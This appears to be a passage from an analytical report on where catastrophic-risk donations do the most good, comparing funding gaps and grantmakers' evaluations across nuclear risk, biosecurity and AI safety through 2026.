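It ended the pause once it had worked out a new funding bar. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, plus some from funders linked to FTX, by comparing pairs and asking which grant they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next. They then sorted the list into tiers and estimated how much they could spend each year if their capital had to last 20 to 50 years.

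Open Philanthropy decided, partly by intuition, to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of its recent grants were in the top four tiers and about 70% in the top five. Its best guess was that 55% would have passed the new bar. It didn't think the other 45% had been bad grants, and it expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or grow, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

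This exercise mostly compared AI safety, biosecurity and community-building grants with one another, so it provides little evidence about nuclear work. Open Philanthropy still had no nuclear programme among its focus areas in 2025, though it had supported the field through separate grants, such as the one for Carl Robichaud's work at Longview. Nuclear groups lost MacArthur's funding and the money FTX had promised, and Open Philanthropy chose not to replace either.

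A reader of Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024), called Arepo, asked why Open Philanthropy didn't do more about nuclear risk, since doubling the field's roughly $30 million a year would hardly affect its budget. Todd guessed at the reasons. He leaned towards thinking that AI safety and catastrophic biosecurity were still more pressing, and added that staff who investigate small grants in an unfamiliar field can't spend that time on larger grants elsewhere. Arepo replied that Open Philanthropy could increase its capacity.

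The shortage of staff time has since become a stronger reason to stay out of nuclear risk. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) can expect to direct about as much money in their first year as Todd thought the whole nuclear field received. Even if an additional dollar did as much good in nuclear risk as in AI, a grantmaker could direct far more money by working on AI.

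Todd also argued that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same amount added to Open Philanthropy. Robi Rahman objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy chose its grants very inefficiently. Todd answered that a foundation with 5% of Open Philanthropy's capital would need to find only one missed grant for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made, as long as the missed grants were twice as good. Another commenter, Jason, pointed out that the new foundation would have to find such grants consistently, and would often fund projects that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. This overlap is less likely in nuclear work, where Open Philanthropy funds little.

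The loss of nuclear funding was too small to overturn Todd's 2022 ranking. Even if MacArthur's exit made an extra dollar for nuclear risk 47% more valuable, a donation that had been 10% as good as one to the Long-Term Future Fund would have become about 15% as good. The Long-Term Future Fund was also short of money and had become more selective about grants, so the relative value of nuclear donations probably rose by less than this.

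### The reply from Founders Pledge

In *Nuclear safety/security*, Rockwell (2023) asked why the effective altruism community gave nuclear risk less attention than AI or biosecurity. Jackson Wagner suggested that governments, universities and think tanks had worked on nuclear risk since the early Cold War, and that outsiders had little influence over the American, Russian or Chinese military, whereas AI researchers sometimes went to the same parties as people worried about AI. He also thought it was unusually hard to know which nuclear policies would help. David Manheim added that no one had used a nuclear weapon in war for over 70 years, and that experts saw little that could be done beyond marginal improvements.

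In reply, Johannes Ackva of Founders Pledge cited contrary recent work by Longview and by his colleague Christian Ruhl, which argued that nuclear philanthropy was very short of money and that plenty of good opportunities remained unfunded. Ruhl referred readers to his guide for projects that could absorb a lot of money. Manheim then corrected his earlier statement that Longview treated nuclear risk as a minor interest.

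Matt Lerner, who now leads the Founders Pledge programme on catastrophic risks, took a more limited position. He called the arguments for putting nuclear risk below other extinction risks strong, but thought the field could still contain highly effective uses of money. Both views can hold, since a donor who ranks AI first on average may still prefer the best unfunded nuclear project to the fiftieth-best AI project. But the Founders Pledge staff didn't name such a pair of projects in the discussion, so their reply is better evidence that nuclear groups could use money than that donors should move money to them from AI.

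Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after a nuclear war. Nathan Young thought that if even 1,000 to 10,000 people survived, there was a 60–90% chance that humanity's long-term future would be fine. Lerner thought the evidence for that was thin. Denkenberger, who works on nuclear risk, argued that rebuilding the population could take 100,000 years, while supervolcanoes erupt roughly every 30,000 years. Young answered that survivors could live on a city's canned food. He said that reserves that feed a million people for three days would feed 1,000 people for 30 years, but the correct figure is about eight years.

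The philosopher Toby Ord commented on Todd's post that his own risk estimates had assumed a collapse of civilisation was around ten times as likely as immediate extinction, but that humanity had a 90% chance of recovering from one. Counting collapse therefore roughly doubled his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, which wouldn't be enough to close a tenfold gap between nuclear work and AI safety. Vasco Grilo replied that Ord's figures implied an annual extinction risk from nuclear war about 843,000 times his own estimate. Anyone who shares Grilo's view and cares mainly about extinction has little reason to fund nuclear work, even if it is very short of money.

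### One thesis for every field

Founders Pledge has increasingly argued that donors shouldn't treat the three fields separately. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* promised a special focus on international stability because it affects several of the biggest risks. In its summary of 2024, Founders Pledge wrote that tensions among the United States, China and Russia made nuclear war, extreme pandemics and superintelligent AI more dangerous. It now says its work on all these risks is united by a single thesis, that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology".

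The earlier, weaker claim, that cooperation between rivals is helpful, is easier to defend. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their arsenals, and rivals that distrust each other may cut corners on AI safety. But suppliers can screen DNA orders and hospitals can buy respirators without an agreement between the United States and China. If cooperation is helpful but not essential, talks between rivals have to compete with projects like these for money.

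The fund's ten grants in 2025 provide a rough test of whether it follows the thesis. They fall into the following groups, with amounts from Founders Pledge.

| Type of grant | Nuclear | AI | AI and biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that include rival powers | $290,000 | $190,000 | $200,000 | $680,000 |
| Talks among the US and its Asian partners | $0 | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Research, journalism and training | $400,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
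| Total | $690,000 | $640,000 | $350,000 | $1,680,000 |

Talks with rivals received about 40% of the money. The share rises to 70% if it includes the $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war and the $100,000 for teaching arms control negotiators about AI, both of which could help rivals reach agreements. It rises to 85% if it also includes the talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those talks could make future negotiations with China easier, but they also cover export controls, which China may see as hostile.

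Nuclear work got slightly more than AI in 2025, but the 2026 grants look different. Founders Pledge described five AI grants for the first half of 2026, together worth about $1.16 million, and none of them pays for talks between rival powers. It wrote that the risks were no longer hypothetical, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos could break into computer networks by itself, and that regulators urgently needed help testing such systems.

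Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three more grants from October 2026, worth $250,000. They support dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, research on how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear use, and a study of an independent centre to monitor space. The space conflict project includes discussions with Chinese experts and an exercise with Russians. It cost $80,000, or about 6% of the total for these eight grants. The eight may not be all of the year's grants, so the decline in support for talks may be smaller than it looks. Still, Founders Pledge evidently doesn't treat cooperation between great powers as a prerequisite for other AI work.

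Recommendations for biosecurity have declined more. Founders Pledge lists three grants that outside donors made on its advice between September 2023 and January 2024. The largest was $3 million for IBBIS, which develops DNA screening tools. The other two, worth about $2.7 million, supported work at the Carnegie Endowment and Pacific Forum on relations between great powers. In 2025 the fund made no grant for biosecurity alone. One reason may be that Coefficient Giving was already spending much more on it.

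Staffing may also have mattered, since advisors tend to find gaps in the fields they know. Ruhl, who wrote the nuclear and biosecurity guides, co-led the fund in 2025 and for part of 2026. Sammy Martin, who wrote the account of the 2026 AI grants, had researched AI risk before joining in 2025.

The fund's grants so far are a small part of what it could give. Donors gave it $8.25 million in 2025, about three-quarters of all it had ever received. Its balance that December was more than twice the total of all the grants it had made. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that giving to the whole programme grew by 277% that year.

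### AI in Longview's nuclear work

Longview has linked the nuclear and AI fields by changing its nuclear fund's priorities. An older description of the fund on Giving What We Can's website, *Longview Philanthropy*, lists its aims as opposing destabilising weapons, preventing an arms race, stopping conflicts from escalating by accident and improving understanding of nuclear risks. It mentions AI only as something that could further complicate leaders' decisions. Longview now lists new military technology as the fund's first priority, with "particular focus on the AI-nuclear intersection".

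The fund's managers are well suited to this. Matthew Gentzel, who runs it with Robichaud, used to work at OpenAI and at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes his job at Longview as work on "AI-enabled strategic threats" and the risk of large-scale nuclear war.

Part of this change is probably only in how the work is described. A study of false alarms in early-warning systems is nuclear work whether or not the systems use machine learning, and Longview would probably have considered one in 2022. But the new priority could also change which proposals get funded, since a study of AI in targeting now has an advantage over an equally good study of ordinary missile defence. Todd expected the programme to appeal most to donors who are sceptical about AI safety, and they now have a reason to ask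 how much of their money would go to AI.

The wider nuclear field has changed less. Axios reported that the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers had a particular interest in AI and space when it started in 2025. But the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) lists the consortium's current priorities as escalation and crises, verification, and institutions and training. AI is not a separate priority, though applicants can propose AI projects under any of the three.

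### A fund that lost its recommendation

Giving What We Can stopped recommending Longview's nuclear fund because its criteria changed, without concluding that the fund was bad. Its page *Longview Philanthropy* explains that the fund would previously have qualified because Longview, an evaluator that Giving What We Can trusted, managed it. Giving What We Can then limited its recommendations to funds whose grantmakers it had looked into during its 2023 investigations of evaluators, and it hadn't investigated the nuclear fund. Donors could still give to the fund through Giving What We Can's website.

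The new rule was stricter and fairer to donors, since skill in choosing AI grants doesn't guarantee skill in choosing nuclear ones. It also steered money between fields, because donors who followed the recommendations could still choose the Long-Term Future Fund, which spent mostly on AI, or the broader Emerging Challenges Fund, but no recommended fund was devoted to nuclear risk.

The next change could favour nuclear work, again for a practical reason. Both of those funds are closing and no other replacement is ready for evaluation, so if Longview's nuclear fund passes, it could for a while be the only recommended fund for catastrophic risks.

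Descriptions of funds can also become outdated as their grants change. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* lists SecureBio among the recent recipients of the Founders Pledge fund. The fund has lately given little to biosecurity, which might surprise a donor who chose it because of that listing.

### From too little AI money to too much?

In 2024 Todd wrote that donors had less money than before, while good opportunities in AI safety had increased dramatically. By April 2026, people in the field were arguing about how to spend tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic was expected to go public, its seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees had also made pledges.

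Some people wanted to recruit grantmakers immediately, because only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. An Anthropic employee warned that preparing for a stock market listing didn't guarantee one. Another commenter recalled that people had left their jobs to start AI safety groups when FTX money became available. When that money vanished, more groups were competing for the remaining funding, and funders raised their standards. Others feared that money from Anthropic would go more to technical research than to campaigns to stop AI development.

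Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Forbes estimated that each founder held just over 1.8% of the company, so their pledges together would cover about 10% of it. At the $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's February 2026 funding round, the pledges were worth about $38 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. That spring, a speculative market valued the company at about $850 billion. At that price, the pledges would have been worth about $86 billion.

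The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the money could go to malaria or universities instead of AI safety. If a tenth of $86 billion went to catastrophic risks over 20 years, that would be about $430 million a year, less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Half of it over ten years would be $4.3 billion a year.

Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, fear that much of these donors' money won't reach charities for years. Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge. They expect many of the new donors to use donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors a tax deduction immediately but let them choose charities later. In the US, these accounts hold over $300 billion, and no law requires them to pay any of it out. The companies that run them usually earn fees on the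 money they hold, so they gain nothing by encouraging donors to give it away.

Allardice and Goldberg's figures on donor-advised funds are less alarming than they sound. About a quarter of the money leaves these accounts each year, whereas the law requires private foundations to distribute only 5%. Some of that quarter just moves to another donor-advised fund, but the main problem seems to be a minority of dormant accounts. They also want donors to rely more on independent evaluators, which would benefit organisations like Founders Pledge. They mostly advise donors to give sooner and more carefully, and they don't recommend a field.

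New donors with wealth from AI could reduce the funding gaps in biosecurity as well as AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI was worth around $220 billion in spring 2026, has already funded SecureBio's early-warning work.

### Does anyone now put nuclear work or biosecurity first?

No major advisor appears to have said that the next dollar would now do more good in nuclear risk or biosecurity than in AI safety. Founders Pledge comes closest, placing unofficial diplomacy, agreements on military AI and nuclear risk reduction among the "most underfunded areas in catastrophic risk reduction". But these areas include talks about AI, and Founders Pledge doesn't say that a dollar spent on them would do more good than one spent on AI testing.

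In the discussion that Rockwell started, Denkenberger argued that preparing for a nuclear winter was about as cost-effective as AI safety because so few people worked on nuclear winter preparation. He based this on models that run thousands of calculations with different assumptions. He still thought AI safety should receive more money in total than nuclear issues.

Coefficient Giving plans to spend about ten times as much on AI safety as on biosecurity in 2026, but this doesn't show that additional funding would do more good in AI safety. If Coefficient Giving holds grants in both fields to the same standard, the weakest grant in each should be about equally good.

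The growth in AI safety funding strengthens the case for nuclear work, at least in theory. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while nuclear philanthropy has grown from roughly $30 million to $45 million a year. If each doubling of a field's funding achieves the same amount, the next nuclear dollar has become about four times as valuable relative to the next AI dollar. If a nuclear dollar was 10% as good as an AI dollar in 2024, it would now be 40% as good, and the two would be equal once AI funding reached about $2.5 billion a year. If it was only 1% as good, AI funding would have to reach $25 billion a year.

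But the model holds everything except funding constant, and Coefficient Giving is spending more partly because it thinks AI has become more dangerous. An advisor who agrees could reasonably still rank AI safety first even after a very large increase in funding. Founders Pledge can spend the same donation in any of the three fields, so the rest of its 2026 grants will show its preference more clearly than its general statements do.

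## Can the estimates be compared across fields, and can they be trusted?

Advisors and funders have published plenty of dollar figures for the three fields, but few of the figures measure the same thing.

| Field | Estimate | What it measures | Source | Standard of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $5 million a year | Expected fall in philanthropic funding | Toma, 2022 | None |
| Nuclear | $1–10 million a year | Cost of research on three-power deterrence | Ruhl, 2023 | Expert opinion |
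| Nuclear | $3 million a year | A sensible budget for Longview's nuclear team | Todd, 2024 | Confidence in the grantmakers |
| Nuclear | Over $68 million | Proposals for up to two years of work | Longview, 2026 | "Promising" |
| Biosecurity | $38 million a year | Current spending on catastrophic risks | Count for Open Philanthropy, 2024 | Relevance only |
| Biosecurity | No figure | Blueprint Biosecurity's ability to use more money | Founders Pledge, 2024 | Praise for past work |
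| AI safety | $4 million over six months | Applications a fund could support with more money | Long-Term Future Fund, 2023 | Score of at least 2.5 |
| AI safety | $3.9 million | One charity's fundraising target | Forethought, 2025 | The charity's own plans |
| AI safety | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Grants one funder expects to make | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Its own funding bar |

Only the Long-Term Future Fund's figure measures unfunded work against a stated bar. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the largest number in the table, is money a funder already plans to give, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap in AI safety. The $38 million for biosecurity is current spending, so it doesn't measure a gap either.

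Even two totals of unfunded proposals can be hard to compare. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* examined 18 public AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July 2026. Their requests totaled about $15.8 million, less than a quarter of the nuclear total. But the nuclear consortium had advertised for applications, while FutureSearch picked proposals from a few websites and left out those that didn't suit its method, so the gap mostly reflects how each group collected proposals.

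### A choice between two fields

In a hypothetical small field, funders granted $5 million this year and turned down $60 million of proposals. In a large one, funders granted $1 billion and turned down $100 million, and the main funder rejects anything below 6 points of benefit per dollar. The small field looks far shorter of money, because its funders turned down $12 of proposals for every dollar they granted, compared with 10 cents in the large field.

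Those ratios don't account for the quality of the proposals. Suppose the best $2 million of the small field's rejected proposals would achieve 8 points per dollar and the rest only 2. Suppose also that the best $20 million of the large field's rejected proposals would achieve 5.5. A donor with $1 million would achieve more in the small field. A donor who put $20 million into the small field would average 2.6 points per dollar, less than half the large field's 5.5. An advisor could therefore be right to send a small donor to one field and a large donor to the other.

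Other funders can also reverse the ranking. If there is a 50% chance that another foundation would fund the small field's best rejected projects, and that foundation's next-best use of the money is worth 2 points per dollar, the small donor's gift achieves 5 points per dollar on average instead of 8. The large field is then slightly better. Its rejected projects are less likely to be funded by someone else, because the main funder has already turned them down.

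The hardest thing to find is a way to convert scores between fields. A nuclear reviewer's 8 and an AI funder's 6 are comparable only if someone has decided how bad each catastrophe would be and how much a grant can reduce its probability. If a donor thinks a nuclear point is worth half an AI point, the 8 becomes a 4, and AI safety, the larger field, is better even for $1 million.

Nuclear work resembles the small field and AI safety the large one, but funders don't appear to have published the numbers a donor would need. A donor can ask the consortium's members what they thought of the thirteenth-best proposal, and ask Coefficient Giving what it turned down.

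### Uncertain estimates tend to look better

Choosing the projects with the highest estimates also tends to select those whose value was overestimated, a problem known as the "optimizer's curse". A commenter on Animal Charity Evaluators' *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) imagined 100 possible grants, all worth about 10 units. A hasty evaluator estimates their value with random errors (a standard deviation of 3 units) and funds the 16 with the highest estimates. It will think that each of these is worth about 13 units or more, and that they average about 14.5, because it has picked the grants it overestimated most.

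The curse is worse when donors compare fields. If the grants in a second field are also worth 10 units but the errors there are twice as large, its top 16 will appear to be worth about 19. A donor who follows the estimates will choose the second field just because people know less about it. Evaluators can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar grants and moving the most uncertain estimates furthest. That requires judging how uncertain each field's estimates are, which is difficult when experts' estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ by a factor of 100.

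### Shared staff and money

The advisors have close ties to one another. The nuclear consortium links Longview and Founders Pledge, as does Gentzel's review of Ruhl's nuclear guide. Ruhl joined Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in June 2025 and now works on its biosecurity team, according to his staff profile, *Christian Ruhl*. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* describes him as co-leading its fund into 2026, so the two roles may have overlapped.

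Some of the organisations also fund others. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* lists a $1.5 million grant, and larger grants followed in 2023 and 2025. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $5 million for EA Funds, partly for the Long-Term Future Fund to distribute as grants. Founders Pledge reports that its fund for long-term investment has given twice to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

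These ties have benefits. Few people understand both nuclear strategy and grantmaking, and an advisor that never consulted other funders would probably make worse decisions. Ruhl studied neglected biosecurity projects at Founders Pledge and now works for the funder best able to pay for them. Funders who talk can also avoid a standoff in which each waits for the other to pay. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes a grant that Longview sized to prevent this.

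The drawback is that advisors can make the same mistake. Suppose half of all projects are good, and an advisor endorses 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A project with one endorsement is then 80% likely to be good. A second endorsement from an equally accurate advisor who judged the project independently raises this to 94%, but if the second advisor just trusted the first, it stays at 80%.

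Giving What We Can's page *Longview Philanthropy* repeats Longview's statement that MacArthur's exit cut nuclear funding in half, although the loss was probably closer to a third. The page credits the statement to Longview, but a donor could easily assume that Giving What We Can had checked it.

The consortium is more encouraging, because its projects give no sign that Longview or Founders Pledge was copying the other. Carnegie Corporation of New York names Longview as a supporter of ten of the twelve winning projects and Founders Pledge as a supporter of one, and no project had support from both. However, the members may have divided the projects among themselves, in which case the split is little evidence of their opinions.

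### The objection when the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund planned to put about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, which one of the fund's managers, Oliver Habryka, had started. Lightcone waived roughly $100,000 in fees because of this overlap.

A commenter on EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed the waiver but argued that conflicts of interest were a bigger problem than fees. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who allocate the money. The commenter thought these conflicts were inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised them.

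The commenter is right that favouritism is the larger problem. If it redirected even 10% of the $2 million, it would affect twice as much money as the fees. The managers kept the final say over the fund's share, which helps protect donors' intentions but doesn't prevent favouritism towards friends. Evaluators could disclose their ties to each applicant, or stay out of decisions about people they know. Staying out is the stricter rule, but in a small field it might exclude the person who understands the project best.

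A similar problem affects the Transformative AI Fund, which received the rest of the balance. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* calls this transfer "a positive signal", since the old managers could have granted the money themselves. This inference is reasonable, but Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund, also plans to advise the new one.

### Giving What We Can's evaluations

Most of the outside checking has come from Giving What We Can. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers six evaluations, including those of the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview. Giving What We Can's researchers requested documents, identified the questions that would determine whether to rely on each evaluator, and investigated those. They spent about 10 working days on each organisation on average, including planning.

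They saw some private information about every grant from Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants and investigations. They were impressed by Longview's network of experts and its attention to what other funders would do. But Longview had no defined funding bar. It ranked its options informally and funded the best ones. Townsend accepted this for a funder that makes few grants, but it makes Longview's room for more funding hard to estimate, because that depends on where the bar is.

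Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants and written the fund's public reports. The reports omitted downsides that Longview had considered in private, and Townsend accepted most of the blame on Giving What We Can's behalf. During the evaluation, Giving What We Can handed the report writing over to Longview. Two Founders Pledge staff gave feedback on the draft evaluation, even though Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund the following year.

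The Long-Term Future Fund had good applicants and plenty of room for more funding, but it kept poor records of its reasoning and was slow to answer applicants. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to give an extra dollar to one fund over the other, so it split its own fund's money equally between them. Its researchers had private documents and only two funds to compare, so a donor using public information to compare three whole fields is unlikely to reach a firmer answer.

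Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* declined to recommend the Founders Pledge Global Health and Development Fund. The researchers found errors and poorly justified guesses in some of the fund's calculations, which could mean that some grants fall below its bar of ten times the value of cash transfers. They also worried about a senior researcher's departure and a lack of internal review.

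None of this was about the catastrophic risks fund, which Giving What We Can still hasn't evaluated. The health result doesn't show how good that fund is, but it is a reason to check the fund's work carefully, because calculations about nuclear war rely even more on guesses.

Matt Lerner, then research director at Founders Pledge, replied that checking grants of $50,000 to $200,000 as thoroughly as GiveWell does would take time away from finding better ones. He pointed out that Founders Pledge had supported several health charities before GiveWell or other donors confirmed that they were cost-effective. This is a good defence in global health, but in nuclear risk nobody does the later, more thorough analysis that would expose a mistake.

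Giving What We Can (GWWC) spent twice as long on each organisation in its 2025 round but covered only global health, according to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* named the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund among the next priorities, but both funds then announced they were closing. GWWC doesn't apply its 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers, and will probably evaluate it in early 2027.

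### Independent reviews of AI safety charities

Some individuals have also reviewed AI safety charities. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, sorts charities by how much more money they could use: less than about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more. He put a charity in the top group only if he was confident it could use more money on top of any grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he helps to advise. Few other public lists estimate room for more funding for so many charities. He warns that he had too little time to investigate most of the charities properly. He lists his own organisation first and discloses long-standing ties to his top choice, Lightcone Infrastructure.

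Mowshowitz objects to judging charities only by what the next dollar would do, because a charity could then attract donations by leaving its most important project unfunded. A charity that funded its best work first would seem to need less. The same problem could arise when advisors ask what a charity would cut without a grant.

His estimates can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 he listed the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, as needing no more money "right now". By the end of July 2026 it was seeking $456,000, and its proposal was one of the 18 that FutureSearch examined.

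FutureSearch used an AI forecaster to estimate how likely each project was to achieve a particular result by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the result was support for its statements from 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries other than the United States. The forecaster put the probability at 39% with no donation, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. Per dollar, the first $250,000 therefore raised the forecast probability nearly three times as much as the remaining $750,000. An estimate that gave only a $1 million funding gap would not show this difference.

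The forecasts are less useful for comparing charities, because the charities were judged on different results. Forethought's probability of success rose only from 12% to 21% with a $2.9 million donation, but success meant that two official policy documents used its research as a basis for action. That may be harder to achieve than collecting signatures, and could be more or less valuable. The forecasts were made without contacting the charities, so they don't reflect unpublished budgets or hiring plans. The post's author works for FutureSearch, which makes the forecasting tool.

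In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor looked for a grantmaker to defer to but found none trustworthy enough. The donor reviewed charities directly instead, despite feeling unqualified to judge AI policy groups. When one favourite, Palisade Research, didn't answer emails about its finances, the donor relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's view that Palisade could use more money. Donors can judge a charity's work from what it publishes, but they often need an insider to tell them whether it is short of money.

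Insiders rarely publish that information. Manifund's *GiveWell for AI safety* describes the public guidance from Open Philanthropy and Longview as "criteria only", unlike that of reviewers who cover charities one by one.

### Has anyone checked the old estimates?

The most systematic check on past grants in these fields came from someone outside the charity advisors. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched for public evidence of how 23 grants from two rounds had turned out, at least two years after the fund made them.

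| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Grants that met or beat expectations received about 41% of the money. If every grant in the last row also succeeded, the share would be 76%. Sempere relied mostly on quick internet searches and left out five other grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar.

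That is a respectable record for a fund that took risks deliberately, but it doesn't show how much room the fund had for more funding. To test that, someone would also have to follow the applicants it turned down. If most of them found money elsewhere, the fund had less room than its list of rejected applications suggested. The fund also shouldn't get full credit for its successes. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000, and his average audience per video then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he was also earning about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he might have made some of the videos without the grant.

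Longview Philanthropy told Townsend that it checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Townsend checked one older set of forecasts using public information and found that the charity had met or exceeded them, which is encouraging but is only one case. In an appeal for the Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview wrote that extra money would go to organisations it would investigate in 2026. That may have been sensible, but it gave donors no predicted funding gap to check later.

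Founders Pledge has acted on some of Ruhl's predictions. It says his work was the basis for its $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war, which it developed with Jeffrey Lewis, one of the researchers. The project may be excellent, but it is weak evidence that the gap existed, because Founders Pledge identified the gap, helped design the project and paid for it. A team that had already planned the work but lacked the money would be better evidence.

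Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* admits that the chief executive struggled for years to describe the organisation's track record. Staff have since compiled a short summary of its biggest wins. As with the Nunn-Lugar programme, donors can't tell from a list of successes how many similar grants failed.

Giving What We Can says GiveWell has made progress in reviewing its own forecasts. No advisor in the three fields appears to publish similar reviews, although the first steps would take little work. For example, Founders Pledge recommended FAR.AI in 2024 and could report how much FAR.AI then raised, whom it hired and what it would have cut without the extra money.

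Anyone can at least compare FutureSearch's forecasts with the results at the end of 2028. But each project will receive only one amount of money, so nobody will see what would have happened at the other two funding levels. A single result can't show whether the forecaster was right about the difference a donation makes, and even good average accuracy across the 18 projects would be only indirect evidence.
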